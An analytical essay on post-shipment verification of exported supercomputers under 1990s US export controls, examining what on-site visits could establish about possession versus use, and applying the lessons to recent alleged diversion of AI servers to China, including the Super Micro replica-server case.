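# What an on-site visit could establish about how an exported supercomputer was used

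## Exported supercomputers and the duty to check on them

A post-shipment verification (PSV) is an official visit to exported equipment, after delivery, to confirm where it is and, as far as practical, how its holder uses it. In November 1997 the United States Congress required such visits for one product, the fast computers that American companies sold to some fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The Commerce Department, which licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, then had to find each machine and report the results to Congress every year. Its officials were looking for diversion, the transfer of an exported item to a person, place or purpose that the government had not approved. Governments now face much the same problem with AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, because they may know who holds the chips but not what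 the holder does with them.

### What counted as a high-performance computer

Regulators called a supercomputer or large server a high-performance computer (HPC) if it was fast enough to fall under export controls. According to 2000 testimony by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the Commerce Department counted a computer as an HPC once it exceeded a set performance threshold. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts that threshold at 195 units of speed in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. In 1996 the Commerce Department raised it to 2,000 and removed the word "supercomputer" from its regulations. An HPC could be one large machine or a cluster of ordinary workstations working together on a single problem.

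Speed was measured in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could, on paper, carry out two billion operations every second. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) explains that a higher rating meant greater raw speed in principle, which is different from a machine's actual performance on a given application. The formula relied on the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the computer fetched data from memory and how well its processors were connected, so two machines with the same rating could perform quite differently.

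A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II, a desktop chip of 1998, was rated at about 408 MTOPS, so an HPC at the bottom of the controlled range had roughly five times that rating. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The rating let licensing officers set a threshold based on a computer's specifications, but it did not show what anyone would run on the machine.

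Governments worried about high performance computers (HPCs) because a weather service and a weapons laboratory could use the same machine. Senator Fred Thompson, opening a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in 2000, called them "the king of dual-use technologies". Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military value. GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) lists the military uses that the executive branch had identified: nuclear weapons programmes, codebreaking, conventional weapons, and military operations such as battle management and target engagement.

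The evidence was much better for nuclear weapons than for anything else on that list. An Energy Department study finished in June 1998 found that an HPC's value to a weapons programme depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good data from real tests. China stood to gain most, particularly under a nuclear test ban, when simulations would have to replace explosions. India and Pakistan had tested devices in May 1998 and could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia already had a long record of tests, so an HPC would add less, though it could strengthen Russia's confidence in its stockpile. A country just starting a weapons programme would probably manage only simple designs, for which personal computers were enough.

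For other weapons, officials could not tell GAO how particular countries would use HPCs or what speeds they would need. The Commerce Department argued that computers were no "choke point" for military production, because many military tasks ran well enough on machines that nobody could control. When GAO asked for supporting research, the department could cite only a Stanford University study that it had commissioned with the Defense Department, and that study had not assessed what the countries of concern could do with HPCs. The Defense Department called high-performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare, but based this view largely on American experience.

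### The 1996 relaxation

In January 1996 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration loosened the controls on computer exports. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) gives mainly market reasons for the change. The administration had decided that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available worldwide within two years, while those of 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. The rule sorted countries into four tiers and set a different licensing threshold for each.

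| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never, at any speed |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; above 2,000 MTOPS for buyers with military or weapons-proliferation links |
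| 4 | 7: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Practically always, with refusal the norm |

The new element was in Tier 3, where the exporter judged whether the buyer of a machine rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS was civilian. The company had to screen its customer and record the end user (the organisation that would operate the machine) and the end use (what the machine would be used for). If it concluded that both were civilian, it could ship without asking the government.

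The Commerce Department approved 395 HPC licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, although GAO cautioned that the new rule might not account for all of the drop. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 HPCs to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences. Some officials and people in the industry thought the companies were in no position to make the judgement the rule required. Distinguishing civilian from military customers in China could require information that only the US government had.

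### The duty to visit

American HPCs then reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute without licences, and Congress concluded that exporters might not know enough about their customers. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998 therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to conduct a PSV of every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported from the United States to a Tier 3 country on or after 18 November 1997, the day President Clinton signed the act.

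The same act took back part of the exporters' discretion. A company that wanted to sell an HPC to a Tier 3 country now had to notify the Commerce Department, which passed the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The idea had come from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research and advocacy group, which had asked Congress in April 1997 for a stricter rule requiring a licence for every such sale. According to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, the House passed an amendment with that requirement, the Senate rejected it, and negotiators from the two chambers settled on notices and visits.

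The administration disliked the result. William Reinsch, the under secretary who ran the export bureau, told a House committee that the requirements were "unrealistic both philosophically and procedurally" and that the visits would waste scarce verification resources (Arms Control Association, *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997). He also complained to the Wisconsin Project that officials would have to go on checking computers above 2,000 MTOPS "in perpetuity", however ordinary such machines became. The Wisconsin Project answered the complaint about workload by citing his own earlier testimony that the affected exports averaged two computers a week. But there were 390 exports in the first year under the act, more than seven a week, which supported Reinsch's complaint.

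Most Tier 3 sales still went ahead without a licence. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) covers the 938 notices that exporters filed between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 of the sales proceed and demanded licence applications for 101; the Bureau of Export Administration returned the other nine as incomplete. The government approved 16 of the 101 applications, each on condition that the end user comply with a security safeguard plan, a signed document that set out protections for the machine. The 828 unlicensed sales had no such plan. The bureau's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) did require the exporter to send it a report within 30 days of shipment, with the end user's name and address and the model or serial numbers of the machines. After that, the government's own check on the computer was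 the PSV.

The threshold for visits did not at first rise with the others. In July 1999 the administration announced that civilian buyers in Tier 3 could have machines of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence, but the duty to visit still began at 2,000 because the act fixed it there. Later that year Congress tied the threshold for visits to the one for advance notices. By 2002 an exporter needed a licence for Tier 3 only above 190,000 MTOPS. The duty has outlasted the machines that prompted it. The text was still in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code in April 2026, and *High performance computers*, a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the export bureau is now called, still requires exporters to file post-shipment reports on certain computers for Tier 3.

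### Who made the visits

The export bureau sent teams from the United States to inspect the computers, typically two enforcement agents who spent two to three weeks in one country or a group of neighbouring ones. On the same trips they also made pre-licence checks, which are visits to a would-be buyer before the government decides on a sale, and explained American export rules to local businesses. In fiscal year 1998 teams made two such trips to Russia, one each to Israel, Egypt and India, and none to China. Elsewhere, officers of the US and Foreign Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion staff at embassies and consulates, did the inspections.

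For fiscal year 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration counted 400 PSVs on exported goods of every kind. Its special agents made 289 of them, and commercial officers or other embassy staff made the other 111. Neither group consisted of computer specialists. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories, who knew the machines well, told GAO that the people who made the visits had received no training specific to computers.

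### Possession and use

The act told the Secretary of Commerce to conduct a post-shipment verification (PSV) for each computer and to report the results, along with the intended end use and end user, but it did not define a PSV or specify what an official had to establish on site. BIS, the export bureau, explained on its website in 2004 that a PSV ensured that an item had reached the authorised end user and that the end user was "using" it as the licence application claimed. Commerce OIG (2026), the department's inspector general, similarly describes officers who visit end users to verify that exported goods are "accounted for and being used as intended".

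Checking on an exported supercomputer has two parts, which require different kinds of evidence. A possession check establishes that the declared end user holds the machine the exporter shipped. A use check establishes what the machine computes and for whom. The possession check requires a serial number, an address and some assurance about who runs the building, all of which an official can get on site. The use check concerns the programs the machine runs and the data it processes, which change from hour to hour.

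GAO's statements show that the visits served their two purposes unevenly. In 1998 it wrote that PSVs were important for detecting physical diversion but, "as traditionally conducted", did not verify end use. A year later it wrote that officials confirmed location and checked use "to the extent practical". Johnson (2000) repeated both statements, one after the other, in GAO's testimony to the Senate. The two statements are compatible if officials were supposed to check use but could judge it only from what was visible during the visit, which fits the rest of GAO's findings.

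Suppose a meteorological institute in a Tier 3 country buys an HPC of 5,000 MTOPS to forecast the weather. A year later, two American agents visit. They find the computer in the institute's machine room, with a serial number that matches the exporter's report, and see staff running a forecast on it. The machine passes the possession check. But every night the institute uses it to simulate nuclear explosions for a weapons laboratory in another city. McLoughlin and Fergusson list both weather forecasting and nuclear test simulation among the ordinary applications of such computers, so the hardware need not look suspicious. The machine fails the use check because the institute has diverted it to a forbidden purpose, even though it never moved.

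## What inspectors were told to find out, and what a favourable result was worth

The two agents at the meteorological institute would have had the Commerce Department's written guidelines for visits to HPCs. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists the six things that officials had to determine. None of the six required opening the computer's files or running a test on it, so officials had to rely on what they could see in the building and what the staff chose to tell them.

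| What officials had to determine | What they could observe on site | What the answer supported |
|---|---|---|
| The serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded the machine | The maker's plate; perhaps added boards or processors | That this was the machine the exporter had shipped; about upgrades, rather little |
| The location, with a full address, telephone and fax numbers and a contact name if the holder had resold or transferred the machine | The building, the room and the person who answered for the computer | That the machine was where it should be, or where to look next |
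| Whether the use was consistent with the stated purpose | Staff at work, results on a screen, an explanation of the job | That the declared use was plausible on that day |
| Whether anyone had remote access, who and for what purpose | Mostly what the staff said | That the holder admitted or denied having outside users |
| Whether the machine stood in a secure area, with security that suited its function or seemed too strict for a commercial site | Locks, guards, passes, escorts | Protection against theft; sometimes a hint of undeclared work |
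| Whether anything seemed inconsistent with the stated end use, including military ownership or work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Uniforms, signs, the names of neighbouring organisations | A possible link to a military or weapons programme |

The serial number was the most reliable item on the list because officials could check it against the exporter's report, which the holder had not written. Most of the other answers depended on the holder's honesty or the visitor's judgement.

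The forecast the agents saw at the meteorological institute would have established how the supercomputer was being used during that hour only. The holder decided what to show them, and almost any demonstration would have fitted a broad purpose such as "scientific research".

The question about security was a sensible attempt to get round this, since a holder may forget to hide the guards at the gate, but the answer was an unreliable sign of how the computer was used. By Commerce's own count, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999), more than half of the computers that officials visited in the first year were in use at utilities, communications companies and financial firms. A bank restricts access to its computer room for ordinary commercial reasons, so an official learned very little from finding a guarded door there. The same guards at a textile factory would have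 been stronger grounds for suspicion.

Inspectors looking for signs of weapons work faced a further difficulty, because the most revealing facts were often not on the premises. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, told a hearing in October 1999 about an American company that had wanted to sell a computer to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he described as part of China's missile programme and a maker of rocket casings. The hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (1999), shows that the government refused the sale after two agencies objected. Those agencies could draw on what the government already knew about the institute, whereas a visitor to its computer room might have met only lecturers and students.

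### The standard for a favourable result

An export bureau official told GAO that a favourable visit meant someone had seen the computer on site and nothing was inconsistent with the licence or with the licence exception, the rule under which most of these machines were exported without a licence. An unfavourable visit meant officials had found that the actual end use was inconsistent with the intended one. The bureau's enforcement office might then investigate, depending on how serious the inconsistency was.

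By definition, a favourable result meant that someone had seen the computer and that nothing was inconsistent. The second finding is weaker because it means only that no problem was found, and its worth depends on how likely the official was to notice one. An official who cannot tell a weather model from a blast simulation will find nothing inconsistent whichever one the computer is running.

The standard was also lower for an unlicensed machine. Officials could compare a licensed machine's use with written terms, but for an unlicensed one they had to decide only whether the sale still qualified for the exception, which depended on whether the buyer and its activities looked civilian.

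The bureau's 1999 description left no obvious place for a visit that established where the machine was but not how it was used. Commerce later used two further ratings, which GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) describes in a review of visits to all kinds of dual-use goods. A check was inconclusive if officials could not complete it, for instance because the holder refused them entry or the serial numbers did not match. It was limited if they could not account for the whole shipment. Both ratings concern trouble in finding or reaching the goods, so neither covers a visit in which an official finds the right machine but cannot tell what it is used for.

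GAO also found that agents did not always keep to their own standard. It reviewed 428 checks that Commerce completed in eight countries of concern between fiscal years 2000 and 2002, of which officials had rated 82 per cent favourable. In 62 of the favourable checks, roughly one in six, the agent had not seen the item. Agents made 104 of the 428 checks at the importing company's office, not at the end user's, and rated 57 of those favourable.

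In one example from Russia, a company had bought thermal imaging cameras to demonstrate to customers. All but one were out in the field when the agents visited, and the agents gave a favourable rating based on a conversation. Commerce conceded in its reply that it should not have called such checks favourable, and said that a protocol in force since June 2003 would put them in one of the other categories. Supercomputers are harder to move than cameras, so the lapse was probably less common with them, but GAO gives no separate figure.

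Of the 26 agents who answered GAO's survey, about two-thirds said that it was easy to assess compliance with licence conditions for digital computers, and they rated software and toxic chemicals as harder. Energy Department laboratory officials, however, had complained that visitors lacked computer training. Perhaps the agents were thinking of conditions such as "do not move or resell the machine", which they could check by looking. Even so, 22 of the 26 said that more training in key technologies, including computers, would help them do the checks.

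An unfavourable rating had modest consequences. Commerce put 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 unfavourable checks worldwide in those three years. A listed company could still get a licence, though its applications received closer scrutiny. One senior official said that an unfavourable check was the opinion of two individuals, whereas a licensing decision was agreed among several agencies. Commerce officials also told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a PSV. The department did cite a recent licence refusal that was based on an unfavourable check.

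### The first year's results

Between 18 November 1997 and 17 November 1998, American companies exported 390 HPCs to Tier 3 countries, up from 279 in the previous calendar year. Commerce had visited 104 of them, or 27 per cent, with very uneven coverage, and reported to Congress that all 104 visits were favourable. A later Commerce release gives 101 rather than 104.

| Country | HPCs exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
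|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Egypt | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Thirteen others | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China did not allow visits to machines that arrived before a June 1998 arrangement, and most of those that arrived later did not meet the arrangement's terms. Outside China, Commerce had completed 103 of 199 possible visits and had planned or requested nearly all the rest.

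The perfect score leaves out two machines that a distributor had apparently sold to a military buyer. GAO reported that a visit had found them, but because the case was still under investigation, Commerce counted them among the uncompleted visits and not the unfavourable ones. Visits that found nothing wrong could close at once, while those that found trouble stayed open, so a tally of completed visits was bound to understate the problems. Including the two machines, the record is 2 possible diversions in 106.

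### How far one visit should change an opinion

Suppose a licensing officer wants to know how much a favourable visit should reassure her about a particular computer. The numbers in the following example are invented and serve only to show the pattern.

Before the visit, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the machine has been diverted to another place, a 10 per cent chance that it is in the right room but doing forbidden work, and an 80 per cent chance that the holder is honest. A visit will usually reveal a diversion, because the room will be empty or the serial number wrong. But the holder might borrow the machine back for the day or alter a serial plate, so she puts the chance of a favourable visit at 10 per cent. A machine misused in place looks the same as one used honestly, apart from the odd careless remark or stray document, so she puts the chance of a favourable visit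 in that case at 95 per cent. If the holder is honest, the visit is always favourable.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. She multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a favourable visit in that case, then divides each product by the sum of the three products, 0.905.

| State of the machine | Before the visit | Chance of a favourable visit | Product | After a favourable visit |
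|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted elsewhere | 10% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 1.1% |
| Misused in place | 10% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 10.5% |
| Used as declared | 80% | 1.00 | 0.800 | 88.4% |

The visit has cut the chance of diversion by a factor of nine, while the chance of misuse in place has risen slightly, from 10 to 10.5 per cent. It rose because the visit all but ruled out diversion, and the probability removed from diversion passed to the two remaining explanations, almost in proportion to their earlier probabilities, even though nothing about the visit was suspicious. The officer is right to feel better about the machine overall, since the chance of some kind of wrongdoing has fallen from 20 per cent to under 12, nearly all of which is misuse in place.

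A second favourable visit, with the same odds, would reduce the chance of diversion to about 0.1 per cent but leave the chance of misuse at about 10.1 per cent. A repeat visit is therefore a poor way to learn about use. If officials had some means of catching misuse half the time, one favourable result would reduce the chance of misuse to 5.8 per cent. The possession check is fragile too. If agents accept the holder's word without seeing the machine, as they did in the 62 cases that GAO counted, a diverted machine might pass half the time, and a favourable rating would then leave a 5.3 per cent chance of diversion instead of 1.1 per cent.

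On the same figures, if a tenth of the machines on the visiting list had been diverted, the chance of the first year's 104 favourable results in a row would have been less than one in ten thousand. If the two open cases are counted as failures, the chance of a record that good is still only about three in a thousand. Diversion among the machines that Commerce chose to visit was therefore probably well below 10 per cent. But if none had been diverted and a tenth were misused in place, there would have been about a 59 per cent chance of 104 straight favourable results, so the record was almost no evidence against misuse in place.

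### Which machines were seen

A favourable visit bears on one machine. To judge the other 286, one has to ask how Commerce came to visit the 104.

Imagine that exactly five of the 390 machines had been diverted, that officials drew their 104 visits at random from the whole list, and that a visit always exposes a diverted machine. The chance that the draw misses all five is

(286 × 285 × 284 × 283 × 282) ÷ (390 × 389 × 388 × 387 × 386) ≈ 0.21,

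so officials would find at least one about 79 per cent of the time. If a diverted machine passes one visit in ten, as in the earlier example, the figure drops only to about 75 per cent. For a programme that reached barely a quarter of the machines, this is a respectable chance of learning that something is wrong. It is a much poorer chance of finding everything, since on average the draw would include only 1.3 of the five.

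If all five were among the 191 machines in China, where officials completed one visit, the chance of that visit falling on one of them would be 5 in 191, or about 2.6 per cent. If all five were among the 199 machines elsewhere, 103 random visits would reach at least one about 97 per cent of the time. Overall coverage is 27 per cent in every case, whether the check is fairly strong or practically useless. Anyone planning a diversion would also have known which country was rarely visited. The 27 per cent figure is a reliable guide to the strength of the check only if the misused machines are spread over the list in the same way as the visits.

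Coverage improved in the second year. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999), companies exported nearly 700 HPCs to Tier 3, 473 of them to China. Officials made more than 240 visits, including 46 in China, where they found no problems. The visits were not random. If they had been, the 46 visits in China would have had about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of five diverted machines. The lack of random selection was the head of the export bureau's main argument against the law.

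### Every machine or the suspicious ones

After the first results came in, William Reinsch called the visit requirement "good intentions leading to wasteful government expense". He complained that officials were spending their time at banks, insurers, telephone companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, and had to return to the same customer whenever it bought another machine. He wanted Congress to let the bureau choose which visits to make. Commerce told GAO that the visits had already diverted enforcement staff from investigations and other preventive work. It added that the task would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper and more of them passed the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. By December 1999, several desktop workstations costing less than $5,000 had passed it.

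GAO was not persuaded, at least about the harm so far. Commerce could not name a case in which it had dropped another visit because the computers had used up its resources, and it had not analysed the point at which visiting every machine would become impossible. GAO also observed that, whatever the merits of Commerce's argument, the duty extended to the machines in China that Commerce thought it futile to ask about.

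This answer was fair but narrower than the complaint. GAO had asked about other PSVs, but Commerce had also mentioned investigations, and time taken from an investigation would not show up as a cancelled visit. Another independent reviewer, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, leaned towards Commerce's view, concluding in *Improvements Are Needed to Meet the Export Licensing Requirements of the 21st Century* (1999) that visiting every HPC in Tier 3 "may not be the most effective use of government resources".

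In October 1999, Reinsch also argued to the House Armed Services Committee that the law made inspections less informative. It obliged him to ask China for access to every machine. Both governments knew that neither had the staff for this, so Chinese officials could agree to ten visits this week and five more in a fortnight, then decline the rest for lack of time. This let them choose the sample. "I assume we are visiting all the ones that check out," he said. A refusal would have been informative if his investigators could name the doubtful sites themselves, but even an honest government would have refused part of an unreasonable request to visit every machine.

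The arithmetic supports Reinsch on this point. A random draw of 46 machines has a 40 per cent chance of including a diverted one, but if the host knows which machines were diverted and never offers them, the chance is zero, and the 46 favourable results are no evidence about the 427 machines that nobody saw. He had an interest in this conclusion, since he wanted the mandate ended, and he offered no evidence that China had steered visitors away from any machines. His point holds anyway, because a sample that the inspected party may have chosen cannot be taken to represent the rest.

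Targeting has its own weakness, though, which Reinsch did not dwell on. Investigators can pick out "iffy" sites only if something has already raised suspicion, so they would miss a diversion through a customer with a clean record. Visiting every site, or a random sample, might catch it. Visits can also deter diversion, as Johnson (2000) pointed out in *Export Controls*. They deter best when no holder can be sure of avoiding one. An inspectorate with 100 visits to make would probably do well to use most of them on suspicious sites and choose the remaining sites at random, provided that it made the random selection itself. Neither side at the hearing proposed this.

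Representative Duncan Hunter asked whether it made sense to keep selling computers to China if it let the United States check only one machine in a year. His question implied that sales should depend on inspections, but the act set no penalty for a country that refused a visit.

By the early 2000s Commerce was selecting its visits, at least for licensed dual-use goods as a whole, by destination, item, end use and the parties to the sale. It gave priority to what it called "choke-point" technologies, those that would most advance a weapons programme. GAO counted 428 completed checks against 7,680 licences for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, a rate of about 6 per cent. The share of favourable results was 82 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the first HPC visits. Better targeting should lower this share, but the goods were different and the newer ratings for incomplete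 checks account for some of the gap.

In June 2026 Commerce OIG reported on checks in China and Hong Kong. It found that, for the open cases it reviewed, BIS managers had not made sure the visits took place. They also had not consistently reviewed completed visits on time or used them effectively to hold potential violators to account.

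## Identity and location: matching a machine to its export record

To check possession, an official inspects the computer on site, and someone compares it with a record of what was exported. For most unlicensed machines, that record was the report the exporter sent in after the sale, stating what it had shipped and to whom. Even a careful inspection can lead to the wrong answer if the report was wrong or somebody has tampered with the machine.

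### The exporter's report

The Bureau of Export Administration listed the contents of the report in its February 1998 rule. BIS still had a similar list in force in July 2026.

| | February 1998 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days after export | The last day of the month after the month of export |
| Authorisation | Number of the advance notice or of the licence | Licence number |
| End user | Name, contact person, address, telephone number | The same, plus the number of the Chinese end-user certificate for sales that have one |
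| Shipment | Date of export, carrier, number of the air waybill or bill of lading | The same |
| Machine | Description and quantity, listed by model numbers or serial numbers | Description and quantity, listed by model numbers, serial numbers and performance level |
| Signature | The exporter certifies that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge | The same |

The bureau estimated in 1998 that an exporter would need 15 minutes to complete the report, which it wanted for both licensed and unlicensed machines. The newer deadline gives some exporters more time. A company that exports a computer on 1 July now has 61 days, until 31 August, while one that exports on 31 July has 31 days.

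The 1998 rule had a weakness because it let an exporter identify a machine by its model number alone, which is shared by every computer of that type, rather than by its unique serial number. Suppose the company that supplied the meteorological institute had done this, and a second institute in another city owned the same model. The first institute could sell its computer and borrow the second one for the day of the visit, and the official would find the model listed in the report. Under the guidelines, officials were to note the serial number on site, but they would have had to ask the exporter for its sales records to check it. The current rule closes this gap by requiring both numbers.

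The end user's address may also be a head office, with the computer somewhere else. An exporter often has to file before the machine is installed, so it may not know which building the machine will be in, let alone which room. It relies on the buyer for the end user's identity too, so if the buyer lies, the exporter will report a false name in good faith.

The waybill number is a partial remedy, because the carrier is a third party with its own record of where it delivered the crate. But that record covers only the delivery the exporter arranged. The bureau also kept the right to ask exporters for records of their own visits to the site, for example to install or service a computer. These records were potentially a better source than the waybill, because an engineer who replaces a faulty processor board opens the cabinet and sees the machine running afterwards, which is more than an enforcement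 agent would normally see.

### What a match takes for granted

If the number on the manufacturer's plate matches the one in the report, the official knows that an object bearing that number was at that address on the day of the visit. To conclude that the end user still has the exported computer, the official must also assume that the plate belongs to that object, and that the object still works and still contains the processors that made it worth controlling.

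Both assumptions were reasonable in 1998. A proper visit normally included seeing the computer run. The forecast that the institute's staff ran for the two agents was a crude test of whether the computer worked, although the screen could have been showing results from another computer.

Labels can be replaced, however. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes people in American warehouses who allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on AI accelerators with labels for "SANDKYAN", a fake company. The shipping papers then allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. Someone who has to satisfy an inspector could use the same method to make a worthless object look like a valuable chip.

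### Machines that had been sold on

The known cases from the 1990s were simpler, and as far as public accounts show, nobody presented a substitute for a missing machine. Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, sold a high-performance computer through a reseller in Hong Kong, and in March 1997 it went to a military institute in the Chinese city of Changsha. American officials learned of this by asking questions through the US embassy, without visiting the institute. The computer came back in November 1997.

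A reseller makes a machine harder to trace from the first sale, because the manufacturer knows who bought it but learns the next buyer's name only if the reseller reports it truthfully. A visit to the declared end user would probably have shown at once that the machine was not there. But China was not admitting visitors at the time, so asking questions was the practical method, and in this case it was enough.

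The institute had the computer for about eight months, and the computer's return could not undo whatever the institute had computed in that time. A late possession check can still lead to a machine's recovery, which is one reason governments like controls on hardware.

The clearest recorded success of the possession check in that period involved two HPCs that a distributor apparently sold to a military buyer, which Commerce left out of its first-year tally. Finding them required no knowledge of computers. Distributors buy machines to resell them, so one could argue that the exporter should have had to name the next buyer before shipping.

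Remote inquiries have also raised suspicions about AI servers. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes allegations about an order placed in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. During a compliance review the following January, the person who placed the order asked the seller to add two people to an email thread. The seller replied that one of them had a company based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February, the Californian maker of the chips for 600 of the servers tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. Such checks take very little effort, but they depend on the buyer being careless.

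### Replicas in a warehouse

A more careful scheme became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer". The account below, up to the guilty plea, is the prosecution's.

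In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors describe how servers reached China. A company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, ordered the servers and declared itself the end user. Super Micro shipped them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

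Much of the paperwork for such a shipment would have looked right. The seller had a named customer, and the servers did reach that customer, so a carrier's delivery record would have supported the story. The false claim was that Company-1 would keep and use the servers, and only events after delivery could contradict it.

According to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, Company-1 had become Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer by the fourth fiscal quarter of 2024, with about $99.7 million in revenue for the quarter. As the purchases grew, the compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged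 for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its purchases. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes an auditor who missed an inspection because he was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense, a problem that better serial numbers would not solve.

The conspirators allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Some of these replicas then reappeared in a rented warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection that December. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker unboxing the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and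 attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes.

The indictment calls the December inspection a post-shipment verification (PSV), like the HPC visits of the 1990s. The alleged preparations exploited the assumption that a label belongs to the machine it is attached to. Presumably the men wanted the numbers on the replicas to match those in the sales records. If so, comparing the stickers with the list more carefully would only have reassured the inspector further. The packing also helped, because an inspector would not expect a boxed server to be running.

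### What the case has settled so far

On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan to four counts, which AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. In March prosecutors had announced only the first three. The plea was part of a deal, and he is to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun has therefore admitted taking part in those conspiracies, but his plea does not bind the other two men or prove every detail of the indictment.

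Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that the company had itself been deceived. In August the company announced that a board-led inquiry had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who resigned from the board after his arrest. *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company has also received inquiries from BIS and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a grand jury subpoena that covers its compliance programme.

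Whether the Commerce officer was deceived in December 2025 is a separate question, and some press accounts have gone further than the prosecutors in answering it. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) says that, by the Justice Department's account, the conspirators used the replicas "to fool" a Commerce audit. The Next Web added that the inspector did not see the actual servers because they had already gone to China. That would be true whether or not he believed the replicas were real.

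Prosecutors said the men staged the replicas "in an attempt to pass an inspection", but did not say whether the replicas passed. AsiaOne reported that the indictment also alleges Sun made false statements to the officer during the visit, but did not say what the officer concluded. The charges do not depend on whether the replicas passed, because a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime and the prosecution does not have to show that the plan worked.

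Public evidence points to an attempt to deceive the officer, but it does not establish whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the deception did not last long, because prosecutors had the warehouse camera footage by the time they filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the inspection. They have not said whether investigators obtained the footage before or after the officer's visit. If the officer already knew about the replicas, he would have been collecting evidence, and his visit would tell us very little about how well an ordinary label check works.

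The evidence about the August audit is a little clearer. Prosecutors allege that the replicas were meant to mislead the company's compliance team, and Liang's statement that the company was deceived is consistent with that. But he was describing the three men's conduct as a whole, and the company had an interest in presenting itself as a victim.

### What a working test would add

Plugging in a machine exposes a replica with no working parts. This is the easiest improvement on reading labels, and it would have caught the servers that prosecutors describe. But it shows only that the object is some kind of computer, so a holder with a little more money could defeat the test by putting the stickers on cheap working servers.

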